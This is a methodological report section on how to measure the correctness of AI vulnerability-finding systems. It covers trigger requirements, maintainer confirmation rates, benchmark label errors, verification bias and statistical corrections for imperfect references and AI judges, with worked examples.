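Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, set a stricter rule for their AI system. It reports a bug only if it can produce an input that enters where the program receives data from outside. Calling an internal function directly isn't enough, because an attacker may have no way to do that.

The system then compares the trigger with a threat model, a description of what an attacker controls and which failures matter. For example, a crash that requires control of a trusted configuration file might fall outside the threat model, so the system would not report it as a vulnerability.

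CODE-AUGUR also looks for bugs in code that the model first considered safe. The model writes the assumption behind its judgement into the program as a check. A fuzzer then runs the program on large numbers of varied inputs to find one that violates the assumption. A violation may expose a bug or only show that the assumption was too strict.

An example from Little CMS, a colour-management library, shows why a violation needs further investigation. The library stores the number of colour channels in two places, and a malicious colour profile can set one to 13 and the other to 1. Storing these values causes no error, but the library later tries to read 13 channels from a four-byte buffer and runs past the end. The agent can use the mismatch to decide where to look, but it needs the invalid read to confirm the bug.

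The system found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, and developers had confirmed or fixed 16 of them when the paper appeared. The strict rule helps keep false reports away from maintainers, but it also discards any real bug that the agent fails to trigger. That is sensible for a tool that sends reports to busy people, but a benchmark scorer that applied the same rule would count those bugs as errors.

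### What a trigger proves

A working trigger proves that something went wrong in that program, with that input and those settings. A tester still has to answer three other questions.

**What caused the fault.** A program may crash in a different place from the mistake that caused the crash. In Little CMS, the invalid read happens in the code that unpacks a pixel, but the mistake is in an earlier function that accepted mismatched numbers. The test program can also cause the fault itself, as it did in one of VulValidate's attempts on Zstandard.

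A patch can help establish the cause of a fault. BUGSTONE-E2E applies a small patch and reruns the trigger, which should now fail. It then removes the patch and checks that the trigger works again, which rules out that the patch just broke the build. All 23 patches in a small trial passed, although only one of the three programs was independent software and the researchers relied on the agent's record of the results. Passing shows that the patched lines affect the fault, but the patch may block only that trigger.

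**Can an attacker reach the flaw?** Triggering the flaw from a real entry point mostly answers this, but the tester must also know who can use that entry point, since it may be open only to administrators.

The crash in `greet` confirms the unsafe `printf` but not the labelled overflow, so the scorer should record it as a real but unlabelled bug. A tester can show that two findings are the same bug by checking that they have the same cause and that one fix removes both.

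### Why a missing trigger does not refute a finding

Like a missing label, a failed search for a trigger doesn't prove that the code is safe. A finding may also lack a trigger because nobody has looked for one, as with 808 of BUGSTONE-E2E's findings, 704 of them in FreeBSD. Wu and colleagues report these untested findings separately from the rejected ones.

The choice of oracle matters most for bugs that cause no crash. A program that lets an attacker run commands may appear to work normally, so a tester has to decide in advance what counts as a violation, such as a new file that only the injected command would create.

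Some kinds of bugs are harder to trigger automatically than others. In PROBE, about 21% of the bugs that maintainers fixed, and 10% of the models' findings, need something beyond an unusual input, such as a particular operating system, precise timing or a person looking at the screen. A benchmark that accepted only automatic triggers would tend to leave out bugs that maintainers cared enough about to fix.

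VulValidate's standard for rejecting labels also makes sense for unlabelled findings. A finding that nobody can confirm or reject should stay unresolved. A benchmark can then report precision as a range, from its value if all the unresolved findings are wrong to its value if they are all right.

### When the recipient confirms the finding

In their NIST-led review, Lbath and colleagues count a discovery as correct when the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms that the vulnerability is real. They rate each system separately on how much of the work it does without human help and on the share of its results that are correct. "Expert" correctness means that a system's results are correct as often as a human expert's, or about 90% of the time if no figure for experts exists.

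By November 2026, AI agents could find and validate vulnerabilities on their own as correctly as experts, whether they used restricted models, public models or models whose weights anyone can download. Only Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, had shown it could do this in code that specialists had examined for years. Agents could also write patches on their own, but only systems limited to partners had done so as correctly as experts.

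These ratings measure precision and don't count missed bugs, because nobody knows how many vulnerabilities a real program contains. A system can therefore get a high rating by reporting only the findings most likely to be right. The published rates behind the ratings also come from different judges and different selections of reports.

| Reports | Share confirmed | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
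| Claude Mythos Preview, 1,752 findings | 90.6% | Mostly independent security firms |
| Aikido Attack, a commercial agent | 96% | A security firm |
| XBOW, 886 closed reports up to June 2025 | 72% | The companies that received them |
| Reports to curl in 2025 | About 5% | curl's maintainers |

The low figure for curl is consistent with the others because it describes the reports one project received, while the others describe particular systems. Curl's maintainer found most of the AI-written reports that year to be invalid.

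According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects by May 2026 and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 by trying to reproduce each problem and reassessing its severity. Of the 1,752, they judged 1,587 (90.6%) valid but only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. The 90.6% rate may not apply to the nearly 17,000 findings that the model rated less severe.

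A firm's confirmation is also weaker evidence than a maintainer's. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive even if the maintainer later declines to fix it, for example because the affected code is rarely reachable. The company acknowledges that a firm may make mistakes and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure. According to the security company VulnCheck, curl's maintainers received five findings from Mythos and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false. Five reports are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a project's maintainers can confirm a much smaller share of findings than average.

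A fix is good evidence that a finding was real, but the lack of a fix is only weak evidence that it was false. Lbath and colleagues report that by November 2026 maintainers had fixed 25% of the 1,871 Anthropic reports that a security firm had reviewed, and 5% of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly. Google's Big Sleep project sent only 87 carefully chosen reports, and 94% of them were fixed. Maintainers may leave a valid report open because they have too many others to read, so a scorer that treated every unfixed report as false could reject real findings, as a scorer with an incomplete reference set does.

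## How would one study separate correct findings from label matches?

A study can separate correct findings from label matches by checking whether each labelled bug is present before anyone sees the model's answers, and then grading the defect the model names as well as its yes or no. In the invented example used here, a model agrees with 80% of the labels, but only 47.5% to 60% of its flags are correct. Researchers have tried each step separately, but none of the studies described so far includes all of them.

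### The steps in order

1. Fix the source. The testers save the exact text that the model will receive, including any callers or type declarations, and record a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if a single character does. They compare the text with the project's own history, because a dataset can lose the faulty lines.
2. Run the presence check. Reviewers who have seen no model output decide whether the labelled bug is in the saved text, preferably by running the code as VulValidate does. They mark each label confirmed, rejected or undecided, and write down the bug's place and cause. They also check that the bug is gone from the patched version.
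3. Run the model. It judges the vulnerable version, the patched version and a source-withheld version in separate sessions with the same question. The net score counts only pairs in which the bug is present before the patch and absent after it.
4. Grade each finding against the code. The graders see the code and the defect the model named, but not the label or the model's identity. They decide whether the defect is there, and only then compare it with the record from the presence check.
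5. Judge the remaining findings by other evidence, such as a trigger from a real entry point. These include flags on patched versions and on functions whose labels the presence check rejected.
6. Report undecided cases as a range, counting them all as wrong and then all as right.

The presence check comes before the model runs because a reviewer who has read a confident explanation may go looking for the bug it describes. For a similar reason, when no accepted reference exists for a new diagnostic test, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies to construct one independently of the new test's results, ideally before collecting any specimens. It also warns that dropping unclear results will probably bias the estimate of the test's accuracy.

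In PROBE's hand-graded sample, the rate was 75% with the unclear findings left out, but it would be 57% if none of them counted toward it and 81% if all of them did.

### An example with 200 functions

Suppose a benchmark labels 200 functions "vulnerable". The presence check confirms 120 of the labels, rejects 50 and leaves 30 undecided. The model flags 160 of the functions, and graders then read its finding on each one.

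| Presence check | Functions | Flagged | Names the labelled bug | Names another real bug | Names nothing real | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 120 | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rejected | 50 | 40 | 0 | 6 | 34 | 0 |
| Undecided | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 160 | 70 | 6 | 64 | 20 |

The model's answers match 160 of 200 labels, or 80%. Of its 160 flags, 76 name a real defect (70 + 6). The share of flags that are correct is between 47.5% (76 ÷ 160), if all 20 undecided findings are wrong, and 60% (96 ÷ 160), if all 20 are right.

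Recall for the labelled bugs also becomes a range. It is lowest, at 70 ÷ 150 = 47%, if all 30 undecided functions contain the labelled bug and the model named it in none. It is highest, at 90 ÷ 140 = 64%, if only the 20 undecided functions the model flagged contain the bug and the model named it in all 20.

The table also shows that a flag alone is almost no evidence that a function contains the labelled bug. The model flags 83% of the functions that contain the bug (100 of 120) and 80% of those that don't (40 of 50). The explanations are much more useful, since 70 of them lead to the right bug.

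### Bounds without rechecking each function

Testers who can't check individual functions can set an upper limit on how many of the model's flags are on functions with the bug. To do this, they need the share s of "vulnerable" labels that are true, estimated by auditing similar functions, and the share a of functions labelled "vulnerable" that the model flags.

Let t be the share of functions that the model flags and that also contain the labelled bug. It can't exceed a or s. The share of functions that are flagged, contain the bug or both is a + s − t, and this can't exceed 1, so t must be at least a + s − 1. Together,

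max(0, a + s − 1) ≤ t ≤ min(a, s)

Dividing these limits by a expresses them as shares of the flags. For example, Risse and colleagues confirmed 39 of the 100 BigVul labels they checked, so s = 0.39. Zhang and Chen tested CodeT5, which flagged 83% of the functions that BigVul labels "vulnerable", so a = 0.83. In 100 such functions, CodeT5 would flag 83, and 61 would be mislabelled. Even if it flagged all 61 mislabelled functions, the other 22 flags would be on functions that contain the bug. At most 39 flags could be, because only 39 of the functions contain it. Between 27% and 47% of the flags (22 to 39 of 83) are therefore on functions with the bug.

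The result depends heavily on s, as the next table shows for the same flag rate.

| Estimate of s | Flags on functions with the bug |
|---|---|
| 0.39 (Risse and colleagues, BigVul) | 27% to 47% |
| 0.405 to 0.566 (VulValidate, BigVul) | 28% to 68% |
| 0.92 (VulValidate, PrimeVul) | 90% to 100% |

Checking the functions gives a much more precise answer. Zhang and Chen's precision figures imply that, among CodeT5's flags on functions whose BigVul labels VulValidate could settle, about 55% were on functions it confirmed as vulnerable. That is above the 47% limit in the first row, partly because VulValidate accepts any real defect in the function, not only the one the commit fixed. Such a limit applies only under the audit's definition of a true label.

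The bounds are also based on counts of functions rather than findings. A model could name the wrong bug in every function, so the lower limit doesn't guarantee any correct findings. It could also name other real bugs in mislabelled functions, so source correctness could exceed the upper limit.

### Why testers must also check clearances and matches

Checking only the flagged functions can show how many flags are correct, but not how many bugs the model missed. In the 200-function example, 20 of the functions the model cleared contain the labelled bug. Testers who checked only the 160 flags would never see those 20 and might conclude that the model had missed nothing.

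Medical statisticians call this verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with a scan for cancer in 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

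Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Scaling the group with each scan result up to its full size gives 67 of 117, or 57%. This correction works only if the biopsied patients are typical of others with the same scan result.

The corrected figure can also be very unstable. Each cancer found among the 40 patients with normal scans stands for 10 in the whole group. If the biopsies had found 2 cancers, the estimate would have been 77%, and with 1 it would have been 87%. A vulnerability benchmark in which most functions are safe has the same problem, because a few missed bugs in a small sample of functions the model cleared can greatly change the estimated recall.

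A related mistake is to recheck only the cases where the model and the label disagree. Corrections can then only raise the score, and agreement would tend to rise even if a coin toss replaced the recheck. The FDA guidance gives an example in which a new test and an imperfect reference agree on 211 of 220 people, but are both wrong about 7 of those 211. If researchers recheck the 9 disagreements and correct the reference, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, while the 7 shared errors go undetected.

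In the 200-function example, the model disagrees with the labels on the 40 functions it cleared. Rechecking those labels would overturn 10 and raise agreement from 80% to 85%. But the model gave a correct finding or a correct clearance for only 86 to 116 of the 200 functions (43% to 58%). This range assumes that the functions with rejected labels contain no bugs other than the six the model named.

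Testers should therefore check either a random sample of all answers, or every answer that disagrees with the label and a random sample of those that agree. The sample that Paina and colleagues sent to their panel included findings that matched a known bug, so they could tell that 4% of the matched findings the panel decided on were also wrong.

### Correcting for a reference that is sometimes wrong

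Doctors often have to evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. If they know how often the older test is wrong, they can correct the new test's score without rechecking every patient. Gart and Buck (1966) and Staquet and colleagues (1981) each published formulas for this correction. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) shows that the two sets are equivalent.

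For a benchmark, the formula for recall is

corrected recall = (F × q − B) ÷ (L − N × (1 − q))

Here N is the number of functions, F the number of flags, L the number of "vulnerable" labels, B the number of flags on functions labelled "not vulnerable", and q the share of safe functions that have the right label.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 functions, of which 300 are vulnerable. It correctly labels 270 of the vulnerable functions and 630 of the 700 safe ones, so L = 340 and q = 0.9. The model flags 240 of the vulnerable functions and 140 of the safe ones, so F = 380 and its true recall is 80%.

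If the model's errors are unrelated to the label errors, it flags 216 of the 270 correctly labelled vulnerable functions and 14 of the 70 safe functions labelled "vulnerable". That is 230 of the 340 functions with that label, an apparent recall of 68%. The other 150 flags are on functions labelled "not vulnerable". The formula gives (380 × 0.9 − 150) ÷ (340 − 100) = 192 ÷ 240 = 80%, the model's true recall.

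The formula relies on the errors being independent. Suppose the model still flags 140 safe functions in total, but more of them are the mislabelled ones:

| Mislabelled safe functions flagged (of 70) | Apparent recall | Corrected recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 42 | 76% | 92% | 80% |
| 70 | 84% | 103% | 80% |

The model is equally accurate in every row, and only the overlap between its errors and the label errors changes. Yet the correction makes the estimate worse in the last two rows. Testers can tell that a recall of 103% is wrong because recall can't exceed 100%, but 92% looks believable.

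According to *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, independent errors usually make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly correlated errors make it look better.

The formulas can also fail when bugs are rare. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that they can give impossible values when fewer than 10% of patients have the disease, even if the errors are independent. Only about 3% of PrimeVul's functions are labeled vulnerable.

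### Why models and labels make the same mistakes

A model's errors are independent of the label errors only if it flags bug-free functions at the same rate whether their labels are right or wrong. CodeT5 did not do this on BigVul. Its scores imply that it flagged well over half of the functions whose "vulnerable" labels VulValidate had rejected, but under 1% of the functions labelled "not vulnerable".

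CodeT5 had trained on labels with the same kinds of errors, but a model not trained on BigVul may make them too. A labelling script marks the first version of the invented function `greet` as vulnerable because a security fix changed it. A model may flag that version because it copies untrusted text into a fixed-size buffer. The reasons differ, but security fixes tend to change code that handles untrusted data, and models tend to flag such code. Cichoń and Dmitruk give good reason to expect this overlap, since the models in their paired test responded mostly to text that the vulnerable and patched versions share.

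Medical AI has the same problem when experts create the reference labels from the same images the model reads. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of AI for dental X-rays, points out that agreement with such labels shows that the model finds what experts see on the X-ray, not that it finds disease.

*Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) gives a method for estimating a test's error rates without knowing the reference's error rates. Researchers give two tests to two groups of people with different rates of the disease. The method has six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the share of people with the disease in each group. Each group supplies three independent counts, so the two groups together supply just enough to solve for all six.

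Hui and Walter used skin test results from a school district and a tuberculosis sanatorium, where they estimated that 2.7% and 71.7% of people, respectively, had the disease. They estimated that the newer skin test missed 3.1% of cases. In an earlier study of patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the same test missed 3.3%.

The method is harder to apply to vulnerability datasets because it assumes that each test has the same error rates in both groups. BigVul and PrimeVul labels clearly have different error rates. Two projects labelled by one script might come closer to meeting this assumption, but the method also requires the two tests to make independent errors. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, although their own example compared two skin tests. For vulnerabilities, a commit-based label and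 a working trigger fit this requirement better than a label and a second model's classification of the same text.

More complex statistical models can allow for shared errors, but according to the FDA guidance, different models may fit the same data equally well and give very different estimates. If the estimates change much with the assumptions, testers learn more by checking a sample of functions.

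### Using an AI judge to grade the findings

An AI judge can grade far more findings than people can, but its acceptance rate is not the share of findings that are right. A formula from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) corrects for this:

share of findings that are right = (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The judge accepts a share p of all findings. It accepts a share q₁ of the right findings and rejects a share q₀ of the wrong ones, and people estimate these two rates by grading a sample themselves. The share of findings that are right is then (p + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1). If the judge accepts 60% of findings and both rates are 0.9, that share is 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%.

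The denominator measures how good the judge is, and when it is small, the correction magnifies every error. Suppose q₀ and q₁ are both 0.6, so the denominator is 0.2. If the judge accepts 50% of findings, the corrected share is 50%, but if it accepts 55%, perhaps only by chance, the corrected share rises to 75%.

A judge can also grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using one set of error rates for both models can make the worse one appear better, with an interval that wrongly suggests certainty. A study that compares models should therefore have people grade a separate sample for each one.

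Adding more judges does not remove the need for human grading. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that if models may share mistakes in any way, their votes alone are compatible with every true rate from 0% to 100%. Human grading can narrow this range even if it supplies only minimum values for q₀ and q₁:

(p + q₀ − 1) ÷ q₀ ≤ share of findings that are right ≤ p ÷ q₁

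If p = 0.6 and both rates are at least 0.9, between 56% and 67% of the findings are right, no matter how much the judges' errors overlap.

All four judges on PROBE's panel were also among the ten models under test, which may be a problem. The panel rejected 27% of the Gemini findings it decided on, so there is no sign of simple favouritism. But if the judges and the tested models share a misconception about the code, the panel's votes won't reveal it, so the blind human grading is valuable.

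### How many functions, and at what cost?

For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share found and n is the number of functions or findings checked. For a share near 50%, this gives the following margins.

| Number checked | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

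In the 200-function example, the margin of error on 160 flags is about 8 points at each end of the range, so the range of 47.5% to 60% widens to roughly 40% to 68%. Halving that margin takes four times as many functions.

A larger sample would shrink the margin of error but not the 12.5-point gap caused by the undecided findings. Testers can close that gap only by settling more of those findings. If a fifth of the labels stay undecided, it makes more sense to spend money on better triggers than on more functions.

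The formula also assumes that the functions are unrelated. BigVul labels four Zstandard functions because of a single commit, so they are closer to one observation than four. Testers can pick one function per commit, or calculate the margin by repeatedly resampling whole commits.

The computing costs are modest. At VulValidate's average cost, the presence check for 200 functions would cost about $335. In PROBE, one run of a model over all 20 projects cost between $8 and $1,185, and matching findings to known bugs cost $5 to $8 per 1,000 findings.

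Graders' time is likely to cost more. Risse and colleagues set a limit of 15 minutes per function. If each finding takes that long, one grader would need 40 hours to grade 160 findings, and adding a second grader would double the total hours.

### What to keep on a small budget

Saving the exact source takes almost no effort, and testing the patched version takes only one more answer from the model per function, so both are worth keeping in any study. A study with patched pairs can postpone the source-withheld arm, because a model that can't see the code has an expected net score of zero. Testers can also skip the search for triggers and report unmatched findings as undecided, but this makes the range wider.

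If the testers can't check every function, they should do the presence check and the grading on a random sample. Suppose the model flagged 160 of 200 functions and cleared the other 40, and the testers can check only 60. They choose 40 of the flagged functions and 20 of the cleared ones at random. Someone other than the reviewers draws the sample, so the reviewers don't know which functions the model flagged.

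If the sample mirrors the whole set, the reviewers find the labelled bug in 25 of the flagged functions and 10 of the cleared ones. Each flagged function in the sample stands for four in the whole set, and each cleared one stands for two, so an estimated 100 flagged functions and 20 cleared ones have the bug. The model therefore flagged 100 ÷ 120 = 83% of the confirmed functions. Without the weights, the result would be 25 ÷ 35 = 71%.

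If testers have no money for any checking, they can use the bounds with a published estimate of label accuracy for the same dataset. They should then call the benchmark score "label agreement". The FDA guidance makes a similar distinction, using "sensitivity" only for comparisons with the best available reference and "positive percent agreement" for other comparisons.
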